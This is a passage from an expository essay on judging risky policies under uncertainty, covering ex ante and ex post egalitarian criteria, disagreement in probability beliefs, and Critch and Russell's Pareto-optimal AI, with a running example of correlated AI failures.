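Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, accept that Epstein and Segal have an answer to the repeated coin, but consider the conflict with dominance more serious. Fleurbaey illustrates that conflict with a change in the climate that will either benefit people at extreme latitudes and harm people at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, welfare ends up distributed much worse than without the change. But if each person's possible gains make up for their possible losses, nobody's expected welfare falls. An ex ante egalitarian would have to call the change harmless while knowing that its result will be a catastrophe by the same standard.

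Janet and John's gamble had the same structure, and so does a variant of Diamond's example in which Ann and Bob can either toss a coin for 4 units or take 1.9 units each for certain.

| | Sum of square roots if heads | Sum of square roots if tails | Sum of square roots of expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss for 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 1.9 each | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 |

The toss wins when we apply the square roots to expected welfare, but it loses in both states when we apply them to realized welfare. Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula with *K* = 1 also reverses the ranking. It scores the toss at 4 and the alternative at 3.61 on expected welfare, but the outcome of the toss scores 0 however the coin lands.

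Fleurbaey asks us to imagine an adviser who shares our view of final outcomes and already knows how the coin will land. The adviser would recommend 1.9 each whether the coin lands heads or tails. We can work out this advice without knowing the result, so it seems foolish not to follow it.

An ex ante egalitarian can reply that the adviser ignores how the outcome came about, and that a loss after a fair toss is less bad than the same loss without one. This is a good reply in Diamond's original case, where the alternative gave Bob no chance. It is much weaker here, because Ann and Bob also have equal prospects if they take 1.9 each, so fairness gives no reason to prefer the toss. The toss's only advantage is an extra 0.1 in expected welfare for each of them. Diamond's example gives us a reason to care about chances, but it doesn't justify ignoring how unequal the outcomes will be.

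### Fair chances in an ex post criterion

Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, try to respect both concerns by taking the ex post approach but letting the value of an outcome depend on the prospects people had. They present this as work in progress and apply it to resources such as income, but the formulas work the same way with the welfare figures used here.

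Their first formula multiplies an outcome's *equally distributed equivalent* by a correction for unequal prospects. The equivalent is the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. With square roots, the equivalent of 4 and 0 is 1, since √1 + √1 = √4 + √0. To find the correction, they add 1 to each person's expected welfare and divide the equally distributed equivalent of the resulting figures by their average. If Ann is certain to get the prize, the figures are 5 and 1, their equivalent is about 2.62 and their average is 3, so the correction is about 0.87.

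| | Equally distributed equivalent in each state | Correction for unequal prospects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Toss for the prize | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 each | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

The toss now beats giving the prize to Ann, as Diamond wanted, but loses to 1.9 each.

The second formula gives more weight in every state to people who had worse prospects. Unlike the first, it can justify compensating them even if they end up no worse off than others. For example, if a tail risk always fell on the same 100 people, this formula could support compensating them even in a year without a failure.

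Both formulas conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle, because they rank the 1.9 above the toss even though Ann and Bob each expect more from the toss. Making outcomes depend on earlier chances does not remove the deeper conflict between giving priority to the worst off and respecting people's own rankings of risks. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that evaluators must still choose between the two if they want to be consistent and to judge risks to one group without knowing how everyone else fares.

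In year 3 of the running example, everyone has the same prospects, so the correction is 1 in both versions and the verdict depends only on how welfare is distributed in each state.

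## Judging the distribution of welfare in every possible outcome

Economists have developed two main forms of the ex post approach. The two forms value the distribution in each state differently, and they give different results for year 3.

### Two ways to value a state

Adler and Sanchirico defend the expected value of a social welfare function that favours equality. A common example is a sum of *concave* functions of welfare, where each further unit of welfare adds less than the one before, as with square roots. Fleurbaey averages the equally distributed equivalent instead, the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. If *φ* is the concave function and *φ*⁻¹ reverses it, the two criteria are:

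- concave sum, per person = *E*[(*φ*(*u*₁) + … + *φ*(*u*ₙ)) / *n*]
- expected equivalent = *E*[*φ*⁻¹((*φ*(*u*₁) + … + *φ*(*u*ₙ)) / *n*)]

With square roots, the only difference is that the expected equivalent squares the average root in each state to convert it back into units of welfare. Squaring never changes which of two distributions is better, so it matters only when we average over states.

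| Year 3 | Concave sum, per person | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No AI population | 14.142 | 200 |
| Shared failure | 14.135 | 200.1 |
| Scattered losses | 14.135 | 199.8 |

An evaluator who uses the concave sum rejects both versions. Each person adds the same expected square root to the sum whether or not others lose at the same time. Square-root utility gave the same figures under Harsanyi's theorem, where the roots represented people's own caution. Here people's interests follow expected welfare, and only the evaluator applies the square root.

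Judged by the expected equivalent, the shared version is acceptable and the scattered one is not. If failure is shared, everyone ends up at the same level, either 201 or 51, so the equivalent is also 201 or 51 and its expected value is 200.1. If losses are scattered, average welfare in a typical state is also about 200.1, but the inequality between the victims and everyone else lowers the equivalent to 199.8.

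A shared failure leaves nobody worse off than anybody else, so aversion to inequality gives no reason to fear it more than scattered losses, and in this example gives a reason to prefer the shared failure. Any special aversion to catastrophes needs a different justification.

The criteria disagree only in year 3, when the probability of failure is 0.6 percent. With square roots, the concave sum's limit on that probability is 0.50 percent, whether the losses are scattered or the failure is shared. The expected equivalent has the same limit for scattered losses but a limit of 0.67 percent for a shared failure, so a shared failure in year 3 is acceptable only under the expected equivalent. If a more inequality-averse evaluator used logarithms instead, the limit for scattered losses would fall to 0.36 percent, and they would already be unacceptable in year 2. The expected equivalent's limit for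 a shared failure would stay at 0.67 percent whatever function the evaluator used.

That tolerance depends on the failure hurting everyone equally. Suppose half the people have a fallback and lose 100, while the other half lose 200. Average welfare after a failure is still 51, but the equivalent is only about 31. The expected equivalent for the year drops to 199.98, and the shared version fails too. Real failures would probably be unequal in this way, since some people would still have savings or a human doctor and others would not.

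### Three requirements and a theorem

The main weakness of the concave sum is that it can reject a risk that everyone shares equally. In an example from Adler and Sanchirico, two people each have 100, and a policy would leave both at 0 or both at 200, with even odds. The policy creates no inequality and leaves expected welfare unchanged, but the concave sum ranks it below doing nothing. It would still rank the policy lower if the 200 were slightly higher, even though the policy would then be better for both people.

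Adler and Sanchirico also consider Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island. The concave sum can overrule his choice of which risks to take, even though there is no one else whose welfare could differ from his. They suggest that social welfare functions may not apply to a society of one, but concede that this doesn't solve the problem for a society whose members all share the same fate, as in the shared version of year 3.

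Fleurbaey looked for criteria that avoid this problem and still allow aversion to inequality. He imposes three requirements. One is dominance, and the other two are restricted forms of the Pareto principle:

- **Pareto for equal risks:** if everyone has the same welfare as everyone else in every state of two prospects, the prospect with the higher expected welfare is better.
- **Pareto without risk:** if nothing is uncertain and everyone is better off under one option, that option is better.

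His main theorem says that an evaluator who accepts all three must prefer whichever prospect has the higher expected equivalent.

Pareto without risk guarantees that every distribution has an equivalent. Very high common levels of welfare are better than the distribution, very low ones are worse, and the equivalent is the one level where the ranking switches. The proof takes the scattered version of year 3 and, in each state, gives everyone the equivalent of that state's distribution. By dominance, this changes the value of the prospect by at most an arbitrarily small amount. Everyone now has the same welfare in any given state, so Pareto for equal risks applies, and the comparison depends only on expected welfare in the new prospect. That is 199.8, compared with 200 without the AI population.

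The proof doesn't assume that the evaluator obeys expected utility theory. The averaging over states comes from Pareto for equal risks, because expected welfare already measures each person's interests.

The theorem leaves open how much inequality matters. Utilitarians satisfy all three requirements, using average welfare as the equivalent. Another option is to rank people in each state from worst off to best off and give more weight to the lower ranks. Fleurbaey shows that these rank-based criteria also respect expected welfare whenever the risk leaves people in the same order in every state. If the weights fall evenly from worst off to best off, the shared version of year 3 scores 200.1 and the scattered version 199.2.

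People may also differ in how cautious they are. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, extend the method to this case. They replace each state with its equivalent, find the guaranteed amount that each person would consider as good as the resulting gamble, and then judge the distribution of those amounts. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are as cautious as square-root utility implies. The shared version is then as good as a guaranteed 199.8 for them and a guaranteed 200.1 for the others, which is slightly worse overall than 200 for everyone. So if half of the population, or even a minority, is cautious enough, it can change the verdict on a risk that everyone shares.

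This procedure can lead to inconsistent plans. An evaluator can avoid them by obeying expected utility theory. But Fleurbaey and Zuber show that if people's attitudes to risk are to play no part in judging riskless outcomes, such an evaluator has to judge outcomes by the worst-off person alone.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) point out in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* that the same difficulty arises even without aggregation. Suppose a cautious person and a bold one are equally well off whenever they have the same certain income. Whenever they face the same gamble, they will be equally well off in every state, so by dominance they are equally well off with the gamble. Any two gambles that are equally good for the bold person must then be equally good for the cautious one, which is false. An evaluator therefore has to give up at least one of dominance, respect for people's own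 attitudes to risk, and the assumption that those attitudes are irrelevant when there is no risk.

### People with nothing at stake

With the concave sum, people unaffected by a decision don't change the ranking of the options, because their terms are the same for each option and cancel out. This is a clear advantage over the expected equivalent, whose ranking can depend on those people.

Suppose 1,000 bystanders also live in year 3. They don't use AI, and their welfare is 200 whether or not there is a failure. In the shared version, the equivalent for all 2,000 people is 200.5 without a failure and about 113 with one. The average is 199.98, so the AI population is unacceptable by the expected equivalent, although it was acceptable when we considered the users alone. It would be acceptable again if the bystanders' welfare were below about 52.

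The bystanders could also be dead. Fleurbaey notes that, in real life, only the dead face no risk at all. On his criterion, how well they lived can therefore affect which risks the living should take. Leaving them out would make the verdict depend on when we made it, which he considers a serious failure of rationality.

This problem has no easy fix. Under one modest principle, we should follow a group's expected welfare when its members share an equal risk and everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk. Fleurbaey shows that this principle conflicts with dominance for anyone who dislikes inequality. The table illustrates the conflict.

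| | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann risks alone:** Ann | 4.05 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| **Ann risks alone:** Bob | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.43 | 1.64 | |
| **No risk:** Ann and Bob, each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Shared risk:** Ann and Bob, each | 2.95 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.44 | 1.95 | |

The modest principle implies that Ann's risk is better than no risk, because she can expect to gain and Bob is unaffected. It also implies that no risk is better than the shared risk, because Ann and Bob can both expect to lose from the shared risk. Ann's risk must therefore be better than the shared risk. But the shared risk has the better distribution whether the coin lands heads or tails, so dominance implies that the shared risk is better.

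Fleurbaey proves that anyone who accepts both dominance and the modest principle must rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected welfare. This resembles Harsanyi's conclusion but needs much weaker premises. It is also harder to avoid by rejecting the Pareto principle, because the people who take the risk all win or lose together.

He replies that the welfare of past generations may be relevant after all. On the rank-based criteria, people who are sure to be better off than their ancestors may take any risk that raises their expected welfare. A problem arises only if bad luck could leave them worse off than their ancestors, which many people already think a sustainable policy should avoid. Fleurbaey and Zuber find a similar pattern for catastrophes. Compared with utilitarianism, their criterion can justify spending more to prevent a catastrophe that would leave people worse off than the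 current generation, and less to prevent one that would not.

Fleurbaey adds that leaving out the dead would rarely cause inconsistency in practice, because few decisions affect only future people. But leaving out living bystanders could still lead two regulators to opposite verdicts on the same AI population, if one was responsible for the users and the other for the whole country. Their disagreement is defensible if the gap a failure would open between users and non-users matters morally. Someone who thinks only the users' own losses matter should prefer the concave sum or utilitarianism.

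### Agreement without full information

Judging by the expected equivalent means rejecting the scattered version of year 3, even though that version improves everyone's prospects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend overriding people's prospects in such cases. They begin with the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that the expected harms of screening, such as distress and further tests, slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

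In a simpler case, Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The second leaves one child with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get the better result, so the second medicine gives each a higher expected welfare, 0.825 rather than 0.8. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa would rightly choose the first medicine if she knew which child would do worse with the second.

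A guardian who knew only what Teresa knows would choose the unequal medicine for either child, but this does little to justify it, because the two guardians would agree only while neither knew which child would lose. A better guardian would know which medicine would really help the child. If both guardians knew how things would turn out, one would object to the unequal medicine, and Teresa would side with that guardian because that guardian's child would be worse off. She can work this out without knowing which child it is.

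Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve rely on dominance, as Fleurbaey did with his informed adviser. Their argument gives no reason to depart from expected welfare when everyone's fate is perfectly correlated. In the shared version of year 3, fully informed people would all want the AI population if it was not going to fail, and none of them would want it if it was. An evaluator who doesn't know which state will occur therefore can't infer whether they would want it.

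The argument doesn't apply directly to the scattered version because the number of victims varies. It would apply if exactly 6 people were certain to lose, since the outcome would then be worse than everyone having 200, no matter who the 6 were. With square roots, the AI population improves the outcome if there are 5 victims or fewer, which has about a 45 percent chance of happening. Fully informed people would almost always disagree with one another, but the evaluator can't tell in advance which side to take. The argument therefore weakens the case for following everyone's prospects, but it doesn't show that the AI population is a mistake. That conclusion also requires averaging the equivalents.

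Utilitarians can resist the argument at an earlier step. They would choose the unequal medicine even if they knew which child would do worse, because 1.65 is more than 1.6. The argument is aimed at people who give priority to the worse off when nothing is uncertain.

It also treats risk as ignorance of facts that someone could in principle know. Fleurbaey admits that someone who believes the world is truly indeterministic could object, but he thinks most practical risks are of this kind. The risk from a hidden flaw in a widely used model clearly is, since someone could in principle discover the flaw.

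### Paternalism and the right to take risks

Refusing people a risk that is in everyone's interest looks paternalistic. Adler and Sanchirico answer that the conflict arises because each person's prospects reflect only that person's welfare, whereas the evaluator also cares about distribution. This is a good answer when losses are scattered. Refusing the risk protects about 6 people and leaves the other 994 slightly worse off, and the evaluator doesn't claim to know better than any of them what is good for them.

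The answer doesn't work for a shared failure. The concave sum rules out the risk even though nobody could end up worse off than anyone else, so there is no inequality to prevent. Fleurbaey calls this paternalism, and it seems the best reason to prefer his criterion to the concave sum.

A related objection is that if Adam and Bill were adults and both wanted the unequal medicine, perhaps Teresa should respect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that autonomy covers only choices that people have a right to make, and that the medicine belongs to Teresa. By this standard, a person who uses an AI tool to manage their own savings has a strong claim to be left alone. A ministry that makes a whole country's hospitals depend on one model is in a position more like Teresa's.

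Doctors and officials may also act as agents for the people they serve. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor should not recommend a test that is expected to do the patient more harm than good. But they think public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed. Officials could move money from services that help every woman a little to more accurate screening, until a mammogram was no longer expected to do the patient more harm than good. This could be justified even if it slightly lowered every woman's overall expected welfare.

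### The same people under different descriptions

Mahtani, in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, denies that each person has one set of prospects, which the arguments so far assume. In her example, a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The doctor knows that a Ms Smith has arrived first and that a Ms Jones will come later, but not which of them is Alice. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient and half a dose is worth 4.

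| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose for the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving the full dose to the first patient to arrive improves both patients' prospects if the doctor thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, but not if she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. They are the same two people, so the ex ante Pareto principle is incomplete until we say which descriptions count.

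Mahtani considers two ways to complete the principle. The first counts an option as better if it improves everyone's prospects under at least one set of descriptions. We can nearly always invent descriptions that spread the total evenly, such as "Alice if an unseen coin landed heads, otherwise Belinda", so this version would amount to maximizing total expected welfare. The second, more plausible version requires the option to improve everyone's prospects under every set of descriptions.

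On that reading, the principle no longer supports the scattered version of year 3. One of the 1,000 people fits the description "the person who would end the year worst off if the AI population ran", with ties broken alphabetically. That person's expected welfare is about 51 with the AI population and 200 without it. In the shared version, the description makes no difference because everyone has the same welfare in every state, so the principle still favours that version and still counts against the concave sum.

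This also eases the problem about bystanders. Suppose Martha can take a risk while Neil is unaffected. We can describe one of the two as "Neil if the coin lands heads, Martha if it lands tails", and that person's prospects can get worse even if Martha's improve. The ex ante Pareto principle then doesn't support the modest principle about unaffected people. The modest principle could still be right for other reasons, such as that the lives of the dead seem irrelevant to what we should do now.

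Such descriptions may seem too artificial to matter. Mahtani replies that any rule for choosing the natural ones would itself be a moral choice, and that a description seems natural once we know enough about the person it refers to. This may not persuade someone who thinks we owe concern to people as we know them. But a regulator may know an AI system's users only by account number or risk category, and it isn't obvious why names should take priority over these.

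### Compensating the victims

The dispute over scattered losses matters less if the winners can compensate the losers. In year 3, the 994 people who gain could each give up a little under 1 unit, which would bring everyone to 200.1. The scattered version would then be acceptable under both ex post criteria.

Adler and Sanchirico warn that compensation usually loses some of what is transferred, because administration costs money and officials may not be able to identify the victims. With square roots and 6 victims, the scattered version still passes if no more than about 12 percent of what the winners give up is lost. Some losses, such as death or severe brain damage, are also hard to make up for with any amount of money.

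Compensation within the group can't help after a shared failure in which everyone loses equally. The money has to come from outside, and Adler and Sanchirico point out that a government would need an external insurer. If a policy covered the whole loss for a premium of less than 1 per person, everyone would end the year above 200 in every state, and the AI population would be acceptable even under the concave sum. But the fair premium is 0.9, which leaves less than 0.1 per person for the insurer's costs and reserve.

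Individuals may not buy the insurance that an ex post evaluator would want them to have. People insure to have money when it is most useful to them, which isn't always when they are worst off. Fleurbaey gives the example of people for whom an extra dollar is worth the same in sickness and in health. They have no reason to insure against illness, but those who fall ill will wish they had. An evaluator who cares about the final distribution would compensate them anyway.

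## Whose probabilities should count

Averaging over states requires a probability for each state. So far everyone has accepted the same figure for year 3, a 0.6 percent chance of failure. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 people put the chance at 0.3 percent and the other half at 1.2 percent. The first half then expect to end the year at 200.55, and the second half at 199.2. The two halves agree on what a failure would do to them, but only the first half want the AI population.

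Experts on AI disagree by much more than a factor of four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These medians don't show how much individual experts differ. The institute's earlier project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mainly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12 percent.

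The same pattern appears in larger groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers who answered a related question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which suggests that a minority gave very high figures. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers many other questions about AI, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

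These forecasts concern worse events than the failure in the running example, and over a longer period. But even if estimates of the yearly hazard varied only a tenth as much, they could easily fall on both sides of the break-even point of 1 in 150, and ten years without a failure would hardly bring them closer together.

### The impossibility theorem

When everyone uses the same probabilities, the ex ante and ex post approaches agree for anyone who simply adds up welfare. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this agreement generally disappears when beliefs differ. In the version that Mongin and Pivato present, two people and a social evaluator each rank prospects by expected utility, using their own probabilities. The evaluator follows the ex ante Pareto principle, and the two people rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. Under these assumptions, if the two people value outcomes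 differently, they must have identical probabilities.

If people differ in both beliefs and values, an evaluator can't respect everyone's view of their own prospects while using a single set of probabilities and a single way of valuing outcomes.

A case with two states shows why. Ann thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.6, and Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.4. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto principle makes the evaluator add up expected utilities, but now each person's expected utility depends on that person's own beliefs. If *A*₁ is Ann's utility in state 1, and so on, then with equal weights the sum is

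(0.6*A*₁ + 0.4*A*₂) + (0.4*B*₁ + 0.6*B*₂)

Grouping the terms by state instead of by person gives

(0.6*A*₁ + 0.4*B*₁) + (0.4*A*₂ + 0.6*B*₂)

A unit of utility for Ann is therefore worth 1.5 units for Bob in state 1 but two-thirds of a unit in state 2. An ex post evaluator multiplies the value of an outcome by the probability of its state. This scales Ann's and Bob's utilities by the same factor, so the exchange rate between them must be the same in both states. Changing the starting weights can't make the two rates equal, because it changes both in the same proportion. The rates match only if Ann and Bob have the same probabilities.

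In *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2016) give an example in which Amy expects sun and Bob expects rain. The Pareto principle then requires the evaluator to favour Amy when it is sunny and Bob when it rains, although neither needs more in one kind of weather than in the other.

Relaxing the other assumptions doesn't remove the problem. Mongin and Pivato explain that it persists even if the evaluator only has to respect dominance. An evaluator could also let the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world. That seems reasonable in extreme cases, since the distribution of income might not matter if climate change had nearly destroyed life on earth. But then we could not infer a unique set of beliefs from the evaluator's choices.

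The theorem does allow for different beliefs if people have the same values. The evaluator can then use a weighted average of their probabilities, a method called *linear pooling*. This could suit a shared failure, where everyone has the same interests. If the evaluator gives the two halves of the population equal weight in year 3, their probabilities of 0.3 and 1.2 percent average to 0.75 percent. Expected welfare is then about 199.9, so the evaluator would reject the AI population.

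### Approval for opposite reasons

Mongin traced the impossibility to *spurious unanimity*, in which people with opposite interests agree on a choice only because they also hold opposite beliefs. Mongin and Pivato give a numerical example, which we can adapt to AI. A country is considering whether to use AI systems in all its offices. Either the systems will soon do whole jobs, which would benefit employers and harm employees, or they will keep needing skilled people to check their work, which would raise wages and leave employers worse off.

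| | Systems do whole jobs | Systems need skilled workers | Expected gain by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employers:** probability | 60% | 40% | |
| **Employers:** change in welfare | +20 | −10 | +8 |
| **Employees:** probability | 40% | 60% | |
| **Employees:** change in welfare | −10 | +20 | +8 |

Both groups approve the deployment, and each expects to gain 8. With full information, one group would withdraw its approval at once.

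In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that this kind of agreement carries no weight. His example is a bridge between a poor country and a rich neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign business to end their old way of life, while others expect it to make life a little easier without changing much. In Mongin's view, a preference alone doesn't give the evaluator a reason to prefer anything. The evaluator has to look at people's reasons, which here contradict each other. He concludes only that the agreement fails to show that the bridge is a good idea.

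There is another reason to approve the AI deployment. If the two groups are the same size, an employer and an employee together gain 10 whichever state occurs, so a utilitarian can support the deployment without deciding whose beliefs are right.

That changes if the losing group would lose 25 instead of 10. Each group still expects to gain, since 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, but an employer and an employee together now lose 5 in either state. The ex ante Pareto principle favours the deployment, while dominance rules it out for anyone who adds up welfare. Different beliefs therefore create a conflict for utilitarians that only evaluators who cared about distribution faced when people shared the same probabilities.

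Perhaps a government should follow a unanimous vote anyway. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate because they come from the people. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not a reason to abandon it. A parliament could therefore have the authority to approve the deployment even if the vote was poor evidence that people would benefit.

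### Counting only some agreements

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed keeping the Pareto principle only for prospects that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. They illustrate the problem with two people who agree to a duel because each expects to win. Their restricted principle does not apply to that agreement or to the one between employers and employees. If the evaluator and the individuals all obey expected utility theory, the evaluator has to add up people's utilities and use a weighted average of their probabilities. The method needs many possible events, and Hayashi and Lombardi note that with finitely many states, there may not be enough events on which everyone agrees.

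Mongin and Pivato raise the more serious objection that people can assign the same probability for different reasons. In an AI version of their example, two safety auditors examine a model that has one of three hidden configurations, and only configuration 2 is dangerous. Both auditors start with the same probabilities. The first auditor then rules out configuration 3, and the second rules out configuration 1.

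| | 1 (safe) | 2 (dangerous) | 3 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audits | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| First auditor | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Second auditor | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Average of the two | 48% | 4% | 48% |

Suppose a right decision about deployment is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Each auditor expects 96 from deploying the model and 4 from holding it back. They agree on the probability of every payoff, so the restricted principle applies and favours deployment. Yet their combined findings prove that the model is dangerous, while averaging their probabilities puts the chance of danger at only 4 percent.

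In a similar example of Mongin's, the problem disappears once people learn one another's estimates and work out the evidence behind them. A regulator with two reassuring audits should therefore ask what each auditor found before averaging their estimates. Getting an answer is harder if the auditors work for rival companies that keep their tests secret.

In later work, Mongin and Pivato restrict the Pareto principle further. As Hayashi and Lombardi describe it, agreement counts only if people have objective reasons for it, as they would with roulette. This restriction avoids the mistake with the audits, because the 4 percent reflects what each auditor happens not to know.

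Under this restriction, the principle hardly applies to large AI failures. Operators may have good statistics on hardware faults, but nobody has an objective probability for an unprecedented failure. The evaluator's probabilities also need not depend on those of the people affected. If half the population put the chance of failure in year 3 at 0.3 percent and the rest at 0.5 percent, everyone would approve for the same reason, but an evaluator who thought the chance was 1 percent could still refuse.

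Ex post economists accept that the evaluator needs an independent judgment of probability. Mongin complains that they say little about how to form one, except that it should take all the relevant information into account.

Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse raise a different problem for the ex post approach. A final outcome in one description is still a gamble in a more detailed one. For example, "everyone ends the year at 51" leaves open how fast people will recover, and they may disagree about that too. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which an ex post evaluator keeps switching between two options as the descriptions become more detailed. The evaluator could avoid this by fixing the level of detail beforehand, but would then need a reason for choosing that level.

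### Bets that make everyone worse off

Financial markets give people many opportunities to act on opposite beliefs. Suppose two investment funds bet on whether a new AI model will pass a safety test, and the loser pays the winner 10 units of welfare. Each fund is 90 percent sure of winning. Both borrow money to place the bet, which makes them more fragile, since a sudden loss elsewhere could force them to sell assets cheaply. Say this costs each fund 1 unit on average, whoever wins. Each then expects to gain

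0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7

But together the funds lose 2 units whether or not the model passes. Trading agents could place thousands of such bets, all attractive to both sides, and each would make the funds a little more fragile.

If the extra fragility harmed others, such as the funds' creditors, the agreement would no longer be unanimous once we counted them. The ex ante Pareto principle fails here because the traders harmed by the fragility also expect to win.

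Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a *no-betting Pareto* condition, which Hayashi and Lombardi summarize. A trade counts as an improvement only if everyone wants it and there is some single probability at which everyone would want it. In the example, a fund gains on average only if its chance of winning is above 55 percent. At any single probability, the two funds' chances add up to 100 percent, so they can't both be above 55 percent, and the bet fails the test. Ordinary insurance can pass, because a cautious customer and an insurer can both benefit even when they agree on the risk.

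Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong offer a related *belief-neutral* criterion, by which an arrangement counts as harmful if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the beliefs that people actually hold. The funds' averages run from a 10 to a 90 percent chance that the model will pass. The bet loses 2 units in total at every probability in that range, so a regulator could call it harmful without deciding which fund is right.

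If the bet had no cost, it would still fail the no-betting test, because each fund would need more than an even chance of winning, and no single set of probabilities can give both funds that. But the bet would only move welfare from one fund to the other, so a belief-neutral evaluator who adds up welfare would be indifferent to it.

Hayashi and Lombardi also describe *Unanimity-Pareto*, a condition that Gabrielle Gayer and colleagues proposed in 2014. It counts an option as better only if it improves each person's prospects according to everyone's beliefs, including those of people who disagree with them. The two versions of the office deployment come out differently:

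| | Losers lose 10 | Losers lose 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's expected gain by its own beliefs | +8 | +2 |
| Each group's expected gain by the other group's beliefs | +2 | −7 |
| Each group's expected gain at even odds | +5 | −2.5 |
| Total for an employer and an employee, in either state | +10 | −5 |

The first version passes both Unanimity-Pareto and the no-betting test, although Mongin would call the agreement spurious. The second version fails both. This seems the right distinction, because both groups in the first version would still approve if they exchanged beliefs, so their approval doesn't depend on either side being mistaken. But neither test would detect the problem with the two audits, since both auditors would deploy the model under either auditor's beliefs.

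Hayashi and Lombardi favour caution when beliefs differ. In their ex post version, the evaluator considers a set of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable of them. A condition close to Unanimity-Pareto ensures that this set contains only weighted averages of people's beliefs, so the evaluator can't be more pessimistic than the most pessimistic person. If the set covers the range from 0.3 to 1.2 percent in year 3, the evaluator uses 1.2 percent and rejects the AI population.

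This rule could give one extreme forecaster a veto. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. An evaluator could leave out the extremes, but would then have to decide whose beliefs should count.

### One AI for people with different beliefs

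An AI system could instead serve each person according to that person's own beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what such a system would do if its principals chose a *Pareto-optimal* policy, with each principal judging the policies by their own beliefs before the system starts. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off.

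In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy.

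A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights can't offer both of them 27. With roughly equal weights it splits the cake, and with very unequal weights it gives the whole cake to the same person every time. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal system has to choose the action that maximizes

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w*₁ is Alice's starting weight, *P*₁ is the probability her original beliefs assigned to everything the system has since observed, and *E*₁ is the utility she should now expect from the action, given her beliefs. The other three terms are the corresponding quantities for Bob. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight is proportional to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20.

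The proof treats the starting weights as the probabilities of a hidden coin toss. The toss decides whether the system is in a world that works as Alice believes, where only her utility matters, or in the corresponding world for Bob. A system that maximizes expected utility uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the coin, and these updated beliefs are the shifting weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never move, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derived an earlier version of this result.

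The shifting weights are the changing exchange rates from Mongin's theorem. Mongin treats them as a sign that something is wrong with the Pareto principle, while Critch and Russell build them into the system.

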